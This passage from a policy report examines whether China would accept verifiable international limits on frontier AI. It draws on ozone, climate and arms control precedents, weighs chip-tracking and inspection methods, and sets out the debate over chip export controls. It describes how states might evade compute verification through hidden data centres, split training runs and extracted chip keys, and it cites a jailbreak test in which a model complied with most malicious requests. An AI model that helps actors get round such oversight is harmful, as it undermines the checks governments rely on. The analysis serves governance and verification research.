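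Zhao and Ortolano regard the fund as the driving force behind China's decision to join, and *The Multilateral Fund and China's Compliance with the Montreal Protocol* calls it a major impetus. The trade ban still mattered, because it gave the Ministry of Light Industry its best argument for joining. It is hard to say whether the ban would have been enough by itself. China stayed out for more than three years after the protocol was agreed in 1987, but the first import bans took effect only in 1990.

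Money also influenced how well China kept its promises. At first the fund paid for individual projects, so one factory could switch while others expanded. In 1996 China's production of ozone-depleting chemicals was 94 per cent above its own voluntary target, and its consumption was 65 per cent above. The fund then began to pay for whole industries and made each year's money depend on that year's reductions. By the end of 1999 China had met the treaty's first binding limits, and it met the limit for halons more than two years early.

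The payments also created problems. Some ministries had reason to overstate how much of the ozone-depleting chemicals their industries used, because a higher starting figure meant more money. Chinese officials worried that donors would lose interest, and in 1994 the fund ran nearly $10 million short. China also resisted phasing out chemicals for which it had no tested substitute. Its farmers relied on the pesticide methyl bromide, which members added to the treaty in 1992. The agriculture ministry and the state tobacco monopoly opposed a phase-out, and China did not accept the amendment until 2003, even though the delay limited the aid it could get for testing alternatives.

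### Illegal CFC-11 from eastern China

By 2010 all members reported that they had stopped making CFCs. Old foam and cooling equipment still leaked CFC-11, one of the most common CFCs, but its concentration in the air should have fallen faster each year. From about 2013 the decline slowed. Scientists reported the slowdown in 2018 and traced much of it to eastern China the following year.

*Factsheet for two papers* (2021), from NOAA, the American agency that runs one of the monitoring networks, explains how scientists traced emissions of CFC-11. Instruments at 13 remote sites measure the gas's average concentration worldwide. Scientists know roughly how fast it breaks down, so they can calculate global emissions. To find the source, they used stations in South Korea and Japan that record plumes of polluted air, and wind models to trace each plume's origin. The models pointed mainly to the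 Chinese provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Emissions of two other gases linked to CFC-11 production also rose and fell there, which suggests that factories were making new CFC-11.

| Period | World emissions of CFC-11, tonnes a year | Eastern China, tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56,000 | 7,200 |
| 2014–2017 (world figure to 2018) | 70,000 | 15,000 |
| 2019 | 52,000 | 5,000 |

The world figures could be wrong by about 10,000 tonnes either way. The fall in eastern China accounts for about 60 per cent of the worldwide fall, give or take 30 percentage points. Scientists have not found the source of the rest because the monitoring networks have gaps.

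The Chinese government cracked down on illegal production after the findings came out, according to Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case*. Other members did not have to restrict trade with China first. The government had its reputation to protect, and the producers, who apparently supplied makers of insulating foam, were breaking Chinese law as well as the treaty. Beijing would find it much harder to punish a leading AI company or a military laboratory. The illegal production also went undiscovered for about five years. That delay did limited damage to the ozone layer, but an AI violation hidden for as long would span several generations of models.

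### From Kyoto to Copenhagen

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions targets for industrialised countries but none for China or other developing countries. The Montreal Protocol had set binding targets for developing countries too, but gave them a later deadline. A few months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that bound the United States without also setting commitments for developing countries. President Clinton's administration signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001. Within about a decade of the conference, China had become the world's largest emitter of carbon dioxide.

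Governments tried to agree on a successor to the Kyoto Protocol in Copenhagen in December 2009. China had just promised to cut its emissions per unit of economic output by 40 to 45 per cent between 2005 and 2020, which still allowed its total emissions to grow. The United States wanted outsiders to be able to check such promises, and Beijing saw this as an intrusion on its sovereignty. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton then said the United States would help raise $100 billion a year for poorer countries, but only if all major economies made their actions transparent.

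The offer of money was an open attempt at linkage, and it worked only in part. Most of the money would have gone to countries other than China, so the offer's main effect was to make China look to blame if it failed. The leaders of the largest economies produced a short accord that allows for "international consultations and analysis" but protects national sovereignty. The full conference only "took note" of the accord, and no country accepted a binding target.

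### What moved China in 2014

On 12 November 2014, after months of quiet talks, Xi and Obama announced their countries' next climate targets together in Beijing. The United States would cut its emissions 26 to 28 per cent below their 2005 level by 2025. China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030, and by then about 20 per cent of its energy would come from sources other than fossil fuels. China had never before named a date for its emissions to stop growing.

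Air pollution at home had made this easier. In January 2013 smog in Beijing reached more than 30 times the level the World Health Organization recommended, and in March 2014 Premier Li Keqiang declared war on pollution. Coal was a main cause of both the smog and China's carbon emissions, so a plan to burn less of it would help reduce both. Chinese companies made most of the world's solar panels and stood to gain if other countries bought more of them. Chinese leaders also wanted the country to rely less on heavy industry and imported fuel.

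American diplomacy probably influenced the timing. In June 2014 the Obama administration had proposed limits on emissions from American power plants, so it could show that it was starting to do what it was asking of China. Trade pressure played little part. At the time the United States was taxing imports of Chinese solar panels, which if anything made climate cooperation less attractive to Chinese industry. The same summit also produced a breakthrough on cutting tariffs on technology goods, but neither government described it as something given in return for the climate targets.

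Under the Paris Agreement of December 2015, each country chooses its own target. Governments are legally required to submit targets and report on progress, but not to meet their targets. This made the agreement easy for China and the United States to join, and easy to leave. Pomerleau notes in *Potential Challenges to a Climate Club* (2020) that a country can abandon the agreement without penalty. The United States left in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again in January 2026. That same month, Trump also ordered a withdrawal from the 1992 convention on which the agreement is based.

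China has stayed in the Paris Agreement, and in 2025 it promised to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 7 to 10 per cent below their peak by 2035. Many observers called this too lax, according to CSIS's *The New Carbon Order*, but it was China's first target for an absolute cut. A country can keep a promise that serves its domestic interests even after the other side leaves. But a Chinese negotiator who must give something up for an AI agreement has good reason to ask whether the next American president would keep it.

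### Nordhaus's climate club

The economist William Nordhaus has worked out how a trade penalty might have changed this. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, starts from free-riding, in which a country enjoys the benefit of other countries' cuts without making its own. If a country considers only itself, the highest carbon price worth setting is its share of the harm:

> national carbon price = country's share of world output × worldwide harm per tonne of carbon dioxide

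If a tonne of carbon dioxide does $25 of harm worldwide, a country with a tenth of world output, acting in its own interest, would set a price of $2.50. Given countries' actual sizes, the average price would be about 12 per cent of the level that is best for the world. A voluntary treaty does little better, because each new member raises the price that the group should charge, which makes leaving more tempting. In a simple model with identical countries, only groups of two or three are stable. Nordhaus suggests that the 2014 announcement may be an example of such a group.

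In the proposed climate club, every member sets a carbon price at or above an agreed minimum and charges a tariff on all imports from non-members, whether or not producing them causes much carbon pollution. Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and tested four carbon prices with 11 tariff rates, from zero to 10 per cent.

Without a tariff, no region joined. At a carbon price of $12.50 or $25 a tonne, a tariff of 2 per cent or more brought in every region. At $50, a tariff of 5 per cent or more secured over 90 per cent of the possible benefit. At $100, even a 10 per cent tariff did not bring in every region. The cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the carbon price while the cost of the tariff stays the same, so above some carbon price it is cheaper to stay out and pay the tariff.

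Tariffs on non-members can create a strong incentive to join. If the carbon price were $25 and all other rich countries had joined, the United States would lose $8.2 billion a year by joining without a tariff in place. With a 4 per cent tariff, it would gain $44.1 billion. Most of this gain, $36.7 billion, would come from the tariffs it charged on the remaining non-members.

That result assumes that non-members do not retaliate, which looks doubtful for China. Nordhaus assumes that governments would first rewrite trade law to forbid retaliation. China retaliated against American tariffs in 2025, and a club would have to expect the same. China was also among the less willing members in the model. It joined in 63 per cent of the versions with a tariff, compared with 83 per cent for the European Union, and when a tonne of emissions did $25 of harm, it preferred a carbon price of $14.

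### Europe's carbon border charge

The European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism is the closest existing policy to a climate club. It charges importers for the carbon emitted in making certain goods, so that they pay about as much as European producers do. Unlike Nordhaus's tariff, it covers only steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, electricity and hydrogen. A foreign company can reduce the charge by emitting less carbon in production, whatever its government's climate policy.

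Importers have had to report emissions since October 2023 and have owed money for them since January 2026. They can start buying the certificates to cover what they owe in February 2027, according to China Briefing's *CBAM UE 2026* (2026). In 2025 the EU exempted importers of less than 50 tonnes a year, about nine in ten of those affected, but kept almost all of the emissions covered. Developing countries objected that Europe had imposed its own carbon price on them, and trade became a central issue at the UN climate conference in Brazil that November, according to the Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2025).

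The EU went ahead anyway, and on 1 December 2026 its member governments and parliament provisionally agreed to extend its carbon border levy to 417 more products from 2028, including machinery, car parts and household appliances. This would raise the value of the imports covered from €111 billion to €265 billion, according to *China Seeks Public Feedback* (Yicai Global, 2026). The deal still needs formal approval. It includes an "emergency brake" for when prices spike, according to *European Council, Parliament provisionally agree CBAM downstream extension* (Silva, 2026).

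The CBAM charge is small for China as a whole. Neder (2026), in *A guide to the EU CBAM*, estimates that Chinese goods will incur about €1.4 billion a year by 2034 under the current rules. The EU imports more than €500 billion of goods from China a year, so a 4 per cent tariff on all of them, as in Nordhaus's example, would come to over €20 billion. Individual companies are affected more. Wu (2026), in *'It's absurd'*, describes a small exporter of metal hardware in Hebei that had no means of tracking the carbon intensity of its raw materials when a German customer demanded it.

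China responded at home by extending its carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025, which raised the share of national emissions covered from about 40 to 60 per cent, according to the energy research institute IEEFA. S&P Global attributes the extension to the European charge, because exporters can deduct a carbon price they have already paid in China. But Beijing had planned since 2017 to add more industries, so the charge probably affected the timing of the extension more than the decision to make it. Chinese companies still receive most of their permits free, and Neder expects the deductions to be very small.

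Abroad, Beijing has complained but not retaliated. Xinhua's *China seeks public opinion on EU carbon border mechanism's impact on trade* (2026) reports that on the day of the European deal, China's commerce ministry asked the public whether the charge and its extension violate trade agreements or discriminate against Chinese companies. Comments are open until 31 December. The ministry also asked what remedies it should pursue, but it has not begun a formal trade investigation.

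Chinese companies could also satisfy Europe without changing much. The steel products covered by the charge account for only 0.8 per cent of China's flat steel output. Neder calculates that if China sent Europe its cleanest goods and sold the rest elsewhere, the annual charge would fall to about €300 million, and higher European prices would leave Chinese exporters better off overall. An AI rule that applied only to imports would have the same weakness, because a Chinese developer could submit its export model for European tests and keep a more dangerous one for domestic or military customers.

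### How closely does AI resemble these cases?

| | Ozone | Climate | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Found for most uses within a few years | Cheap for electricity, harder for steel | None for the most capable models |
| Number of producers | Few makers of CFCs, many users | Almost every company and household | Perhaps two dozen frontier developers, many more users |
| Detectability | Air samples from outside the country | Energy data and satellites | Some large data centres; few outward signs of what a model can do |
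| Military value | Low | Low to moderate | High |
| Gain from defection | Sales of cheap chemicals | Cheaper energy and exports | A possible lead over a rival power |

Substitutes made the ozone treaty much easier to accept. The American company DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, could sell the replacements, and it supported international limits before the treaty existed. An AI developer that must stop at a certain level of capability has nothing comparable to sell. Narrower AI rules leave companies an alternative. A company barred from publishing the parameters of a dangerous model, for example, could still sell access to the model through its own servers, with safeguards in place.

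AI most resembles the ozone case in having a small number of frontier developers, but CFC-11 shows how this advantage can disappear. Once a technology is cheap and familiar, small producers can secretly revive it. As training costs fall, more groups will be able to build what only the leading companies can build today.

China could not keep its CFC emissions secret, because the wind carried them to instruments in South Korea and Japan. An AI model emits nothing that instruments abroad could detect, so other governments would depend much more on what each side lets them see. If members could not tell who was complying, they would either impose no trade penalties or impose them on rivals out of suspicion.

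AI differs most clearly from both environmental cases in its military value. Armed forces used halons to put out fires in tanks and aircraft, and governments could let them keep existing stocks without undermining the treaty. A similar exemption for military AI would exclude some of the most dangerous systems from the agreement. Nordhaus's model assumes that governments want to maximise their economic welfare, but a government that fears military inferiority may accept a much larger trade loss than the model predicts.

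A club also needs founders that accept its rule. The countries that banned trade in CFCs with outsiders were cutting their own production. The US government rejects limits on the capability of American models, so it could not honestly impose a tariff on China for refusing such limits. Other countries could start a club without the United States or China, but they would then have to penalise both, which is unlikely because they depend on the United States.

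Countries had unusually little to gain by defecting from the ozone agreement. American officials estimated in the late 1980s that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States far more than it cost, even if no other country did the same. With climate, a country saves money if it keeps polluting while others cut. A country that broke an AI agreement might gain a decisive advantage, which would be larger the more faithfully its rival kept to the limit. A cap on capability therefore looks at least as hard to sustain as Nordhaus's $100 carbon price, while a duty to report incidents looks more like the $12.50 one.

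This would change if leaders believed that a certain kind of AI system would be disastrous for whoever built it. Nordhaus left thresholds beyond which damage is unlimited out of the model, and notes that they raise different problems. Such a threshold might deter a single country from defecting, because it would suffer the damage too. But Washington and Beijing would both have to believe this about the same kind of system, and a tariff could not persuade either of them.

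## Could limits on AI be verified, and has China accepted inspection before?

Instruments abroad cannot detect a forbidden AI model, so governments would have to verify a limit on AI by tracking chips, entering data centres and questioning engineers. China has let foreign inspectors into its chemical plants hundreds of times, but it has never accepted a negotiated cap on its nuclear weapons or allowed foreigners to count them.

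### China's arms control record

China denounced the first nuclear test ban treaty in 1963 as a plot by the superpowers to keep their monopoly, and it exploded its first bomb the next year. Its attitude softened as the Cold War ended. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, then signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993 and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty required little of China, because it recognises China as one of five nuclear powers. International inspectors can visit some Chinese civilian nuclear sites under a separate voluntary agreement, but China chooses which sites to offer and excludes its weapons programme.

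The chemical weapons treaty is a better precedent for AI, because it brings inspectors into ordinary companies. Governments declare the plants that make or use certain chemicals, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons check those declarations on site. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office, reports that China had received 701 inspections by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites. Beijing says this is more than any other member has received, which partly reflects the size of its chemical industry. The inspections have continued even though chemical companies, like AI companies, have trade secrets.

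Those visits cover sites that China has declared. Any member may also demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which has no right to refuse. But Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that no government has ever used this power. Nobody knows whether Beijing or Washington would open a suspicious building that it had not declared.

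Neither China nor the United States has ratified the nuclear test ban treaty, so it is not in force and its inspectors cannot demand access to a test site. China says it has kept to a moratorium on testing, and it hosts several of the treaty's monitoring stations. American officials accuse it of secretly setting off a nuclear explosion in June 2020 equivalent to 10 tons of TNT, compared with about 15,000 tons at Hiroshima. The treaty bans even the smallest nuclear explosion, but its monitoring network can reliably identify only much larger ones. In October 2026 the US mission to the United Nations called the treaty "unverifiable", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026).

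Beijing resists most when talks concern its own arsenal. The United States and China discussed nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China suspended the talks in July 2024, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. It has traditionally refused to negotiate limits until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. China's 2025 white paper on arms control was its first in 20 years. *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* (Rust, 2025) warned that it might disappoint readers who wanted more detail about the arsenal. The white paper calls for nuclear transparency to be voluntary and argues that "transparency in intentions and policies is of the most practical significance". If Beijing took the same view of AI, it would offer statements of policy instead of the data Washington wanted.

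American and Chinese officials have since resumed contacts on nuclear weapons, meeting quietly during 2026. CNN reported in October that they had discussed visits to each other's nuclear sites. CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) repeats CNN's account that China raised the idea first, but senior Chinese officials denied this to the Arms Control Association. Before meeting Trump and Putin in Shenzhen in November, Xi issued a statement that left out the usual demand for deep cuts first, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). That omission may not mean a new policy, and the three leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks without announcing any steps towards limits.

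### Does an agreement need a crisis first?

McGuire, who worked on US-Russian arms control before moving to AI policy, doubts that China would accept limits on AI as things stand. By McGuire's account, American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing of substance until the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Within a year they had agreed on a hotline and a ban on nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. McGuire also says that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that the Soviet Union's concessions contributed to its decline.

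Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also think that a disaster or near miss could make rivals cooperate quickly. They add that even then, governments might cooperate only if they could check on each other.

The history doesn't fit McGuire's account neatly. In 1959, three years before the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Antarctic Treaty, which bans military bases on the continent and lets members inspect each other's stations at any time. China joined or signed its three treaties of the 1990s without having been through a similar crisis. It was probably trying to repair its reputation after the Tiananmen killings, and it wanted a say in rules that other governments were going to write anyway.

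Most of these agreements required less of China than a cap on AI would. The test ban comes closest, because China accepted it after only 45 tests, when the United States had carried out more than 1,000. But China signed only after finishing a last series of tests in July 1996, and it could go on building warheads to designs it had already tested. It might similarly accept a limit on AI once it thought its models were good enough, even without a crisis. The test ban gives much less reason to expect it to accept one while it is still trying to catch up.

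The 1963 treaty also shows how much depends on verification. A crisis had made Washington and Moscow willing to agree, but they could not settle on inspections to detect underground tests, so they left underground tests out of the treaty and banned only the tests they could detect from outside. The alarm over the Mythos model has not yet led to any limits on AI.

### How inspectors could check a limit on AI

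McGuire also says that any agreement limiting China's AI would be "impossible to verify". Verification specialists are more hopeful, although they expect most of the tools to take years. Baker and colleagues say inspectors must confirm that declared computing is what its owner says it is, and make sure that nobody is doing large-scale computing in secret.

Verification would most obviously start with a register that follows each AI chip from the factory to a data centre. This is practical for new chips because so few companies can make them. Including China would require access to SMIC and Chinese memory makers as well as TSMC and its suppliers. Older chips are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to count 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. It estimates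 that governments could trace much of the rest but would still have about a million chips unaccounted for.

A register is useful only if the chips stay at their recorded locations. One way to check is to measure how long a chip takes to answer servers in known places. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of two milliseconds or less means the chip is within 200 kilometres of the server. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate this method as highly effective and think the United States could introduce it in about a year. The method reveals little about chips in transit or in a warehouse. Each chip proves its identity with a secret key, so anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be elsewhere. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats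 key extraction as the main security problem.

Inspectors could also visit sites to count the chips, compare serial numbers with the register and install cameras to make sure that nothing leaves. Governments could start this immediately. It would partly meet Cai Cuihong's objection to intrusive audits, because an inspector can count chips without seeing a model's parameters or training data. Inspectors should also switch the machines on, because a visit can be staged. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald describe how the accused allegedly filled a site with dummy servers that carried copied serial-number stickers, while one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

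Counting chips does not reveal what they are doing. Security features inside a chip could record its work, which would give inspectors the clearest view, but each government would have to trust hardware that its rival might have designed. Beijing has already accused Nvidia of security flaws in the H20, and Washington would be unlikely to rely on a monitor built into a Huawei chip. Baker and colleagues suggest separate devices that both sides have examined, which would either copy the data passing between chips or measure how much electricity the chips use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring a data centre's link to the outside world instead, so inspectors would not have to attach a device to every chip.

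A simpler method is to limit how much data can enter or leave each group of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of groups of 128 chips. A slow outside connection would be enough for a finished model to answer questions in text, but not for thousands of chips to exchange the updates needed to train a new model. Inspectors would need access to the cables but not to any code.

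To check what a particular computation was for, inspectors could ask the owner for a log and rerun part of the work. They would accept the entries whose results matched, then add up the chip-hours to see whether enough were unaccounted for to allow a forbidden training run. The owner would have to hand over code and data, so inspectors would have to do the rerun in a data centre that both governments trusted not to leak them, and none exists. A less intrusive option would be for auditors to check how much capacity a cloud company had rented to each customer, but that would not show what the customers did with the chips.

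Whistleblowers and spies could find what all these methods miss. Scher suggests copying an American financial regulator that gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could also offer asylum to informants and their families. These incentives would probably reveal more about American companies than Chinese ones, because an engineer in China who spoke to foreign inspectors could be prosecuted for espionage. National intelligence agencies do not need the other side's permission, but they are often unwilling to show their evidence, so the accused government can deny the charge.

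| Method | Readiness | Intrusiveness | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Soon for new chips, partial for old ones | Low to moderate | Perhaps a million chips with no known owner |
| Location checks by signal delay | About a year | Low | Stolen keys; chips in storage |
| Inspection of data centres | Now | High, though inspectors need not see models | Undeclared sites and staged visits |
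| Monitoring inside chips | Years | Potentially very high | Neither side trusts the other's chips |
| Network and power monitoring | Years; simple versions sooner | Moderate to high | Little testing against a determined state |
| Rerunning declared work | Years | High | No data centre that both sides trust |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Now | Moderate | Depends on people's willingness to talk |
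| National intelligence | Now | High, but needs no consent | Evidence that is hard to share |

Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually combine such methods so that each compensates for the others' failures. But they expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. The methods available now depend mainly on physical access and on people, and governments find both politically difficult.

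### How would a ban on large training runs work?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes to ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The ban is strict enough to prohibit training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 again, since that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Koopmanschap and Barten found three other proposals with a fixed limit, one at 10²⁵ operations and two at 10²⁷.

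An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision commonly used for training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40 per cent of that speed. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, which gives:

> chips × days = 10²⁴ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400) ≈ 29,000

A developer could reach the limit with 1,000 chips in 29 days, or with 10,000 chips in three. The same calculation for the other limits gives these training times:

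| Limit on operations | 100 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 8 years | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ | 790 years | 79 years | 8 years | 290 days |

The highest limit would be much easier to enforce. A developer would need about 80,000 chips to break it within a year, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei's Horinger campus contains roughly that many. Satellites have already found that campus. Ten thousand H100s use about 10 megawatts, and a data centre of that size usually needs large cooling towers or chillers that look out of place on a small building. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, software that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size.

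Suppose instead that the limit is 10²⁴ and a company secretly runs 1,000 chips for a month. The building would use about one megawatt and have cooling units like those on a hospital or supermarket, so satellites would probably miss it. Inspectors might find that 1,000 registered chips were missing from their site, or an engineer might report the project. If the company released the model, testers might notice that it was more capable than its declared training could explain. That last clue would come only after training had finished, and the others could easily come that late too. By then the company could have copied the model's parameters to a place inspectors did not know about.

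A low limit is also hard to enforce at sites that inspectors know well. On the same assumptions, Horinger could perform 10²⁴ operations in about nine hours, or 0.1 per cent of a year. If that were the limit, inspectors would have to account for almost every hour of every chip's work to rule out a single forbidden run. With a limit of 10²⁷, they could miss a tenth of the site's work and still be confident that it had not trained a forbidden model that year.

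Verification would be harder if a government tried to hide a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think the largest would be difficult to conceal. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a state could put data centres on the seabed, and whether heat, noise or images would reveal them. A developer might also split a training run among several sites of about 5,000 chips, each less conspicuous than a single large centre. This is one reason *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours tracking chips over searching for buildings.

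Any fixed limit also becomes less effective over time. The draft agreement with the 10²⁴ limit cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability to about a third each year. At that rate, after three years a developer could match today's 10²⁴-operation model with 100 H100s in about 11 days. Negotiators would then have to lower the limit until satellites could no longer help detect violations, or accept that it no longer blocks the capabilities they meant to block. The nuclear test ban is a warning against lowering it that far, because a rule stricter than instruments can check leads to accusations that nobody can settle.

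### Open-weight models and research

A limit on training covers an open-weight model only until its developer publishes it. After that, others can train it further, often with far less computing than the original training took. The draft agreement sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations for further training, which 100 H100s could reach in about a month. Inspectors could make sure a closed model's parameters never left a few guarded data centres and monitor how people used the model there, but they could not do either for an open-weight model once thousands of people had downloaded it.

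Open-weight models are easier to check in one respect, because any government can test them without the developer's permission. If China promised that its developers would not release open-weight models that could help someone make a pathogen, American testers could check each new release. This might deter further breaches, but the testers would discover a breach only after the dangerous model was public, when its release could not be undone.

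Algorithmic research is even harder to monitor. Scher cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100s to produce about half of the algorithmic innovations in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Eight H100s fit in a single server, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such server in the world. But researchers often need many more chips to confirm that an idea works at full scale, so the later stages of a project are easier to notice.

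Inspectors would therefore have to watch people as well as chips. Scher thinks tens of thousands of researchers have the relevant skills. Their employers might have to accept permanent auditors, like the inspectors the United States has stationed at every nuclear power plant since 1978. An AI system could also read a company's code and report only possible violations, which would protect trade secrets if both governments trusted the system. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut effort on forbidden research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level.

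Restricting research would slow AI progress a good deal, but it would have serious drawbacks. Governments would be policing what scientists may study, and American courts might treat some of the restrictions as limits on free speech. Enforcement will also change as AI systems take over research. People may object less to close monitoring of an AI system than of a scientist, but the system is easy to copy and may need only a small computer. A secret project with few human researchers would also have few people who could expose it.

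### Which commitments need little checking?

How much verification an agreement needs depends on what each side could gain by cheating and how visible the cheating would be. A government would gain little by secretly ignoring shared advice on testing, but might gain a great deal by secretly exceeding a cap on capability.

| Commitment | What the other side would need to check | Verification needed |
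|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | Whether officials attend | Almost none |
| Exchange of test methods | Whether the methods work | Little, since each side can try them |
| Incident alerts | Whether a government has hidden a failure | Little to begin with, much if reporting is compulsory |
| Testing of open-weight models | How the published model behaves | Little, but only after release |
| Testing of closed models | Whether the tested model is the one in use | Moderate |
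| Human control of weapons | What happens inside command posts | Much, with no good method |
| Training limit of 10²⁷ operations | Large data centres and most AI chips | Much, partly possible now |
| Training limit of 10²⁴ operations | Nearly every AI chip | Very much |
| Ban on some AI research | People, code and small computers | Very much |

The commitment made in Lima in 2024 to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons shows that governments sometimes accept a promise they cannot check. Each government has its own reasons to keep this promise, because no leader wants software to start a nuclear war. Governments have less reason to keep a similar promise about conventional weapons, because a faster automated system could win a battle.

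Closed models could be tested in a secure area of a chip that runs only code both governments have approved. One side would supply the model and the other the test, and neither would see the other's secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects simple versions of this soon but warns that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a powerful state. The tests are also immature, so a model could pass a properly run test and still be dangerous.

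McGuire's claim that nobody could verify an AI agreement is too sweeping. It is close to the truth for a ban on research or a very low training limit, but wrong for shared testing and too pessimistic for a limit that only the largest data centres could break. China has accepted inspectors at declared industrial sites when the same rules applied to everyone, but has refused to let them near its most important weapons. It might let inspectors count chips in a commercial data centre, but getting them into a military one would be much harder.

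The United States would face the same choice, and has not offered to open its data centres to Chinese inspectors either. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes and exercises in which specialists try to defeat the checks. The two governments could begin with one commercial data centre in each country and older chips that hold no valuable models. American officials could test location checks even sooner by making them a condition of selling chips.

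## Should chip controls be tightened, traded or kept out of the talks?

The Americans who follow the AI talks most closely disagree about how to use chip controls. McGuire wants Washington to tighten them first, so that Beijing later has a reason to accept limits on AI. Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and McGuire's colleague at the Council on Foreign Relations, would consider easing them in return for a safety agreement. Sheehan wants to keep chips out of safety talks entirely.

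Their positions overlap. McGuire also wants the AI talks to exclude export controls, and Mallaby would keep the controls until China offered something in return. American policy in late 2026 is closest to what McGuire wants. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the September talks on the system left out chip controls. In November the Commerce Department tightened the controls. But Washington has also approved sales of the H200 chip, which McGuire opposes.

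### Tighten the controls first

McGuire sees three ways to change Beijing's attitude to limits on AI. Washington could loosen its chip controls and hope that China kept its side of an agreement. It could wait for a disaster frightening enough to change China's position. Or it could apply "maximum pressure" by closing every loophole in the controls, which he thinks would extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24.

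China has little reason to accept a limit now, because it believes it can catch up. McGuire expects that this would change if the United States were two years ahead and its lead were growing. Chinese leaders would fear what American models could do to their country, so they would want a limit on both sides even if it held American developers back only modestly. They would also be more likely to comply, because the United States could use its better models to detect and punish cheating.

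The plan is weak on the American side because it ends with Washington accepting some constraint on its own models, and Trump already resists constraints to protect a much smaller lead. A president with a two-year lead might see even less reason to bargain. Domino Theory reports McGuire's view that a large lead would let the United States develop the AI rules it thinks best and then push China to adopt them. Those would be unilateral American rules, which Cai Cuihong says China will not accept.

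Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy memo from May, argues that if Chinese developers are close behind, American ones will feel pressure to release models without enough testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It supports safety talks with China, but expects them to go best when the American advantage is large.

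The company also argues that Chinese developers are less careful. It says only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In an American government test that used a common jailbreaking technique, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it could profit from the policy it recommends. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance made a similar point about an Anthropic policy essay. This conflict of interest is a reason to check Anthropic's argument, but isn't enough to dismiss it. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, responds to the argument more directly in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He doubts that a large American lead would necessarily be safer, and cites a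 theoretical study of AI races in which extra competitors sometimes reduced the danger.

American companies also race each other, and a longer lead over China would not stop that. Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down in September, when Chinese developers were only months behind, so a narrow lead does not rule out caution. But Amodei's warning at the time that Chinese companies might pull ahead is an example of the pressure the memo describes.

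### Trade them for a safety agreement

Mallaby supported the chip controls in 2023. DeepSeek's success in 2025 gave him doubts, and a trip to China in 2026 strengthened them. He told The Wire China that he had about 30 conversations on AI in eight days and was surprised that people raised safety without prompting.

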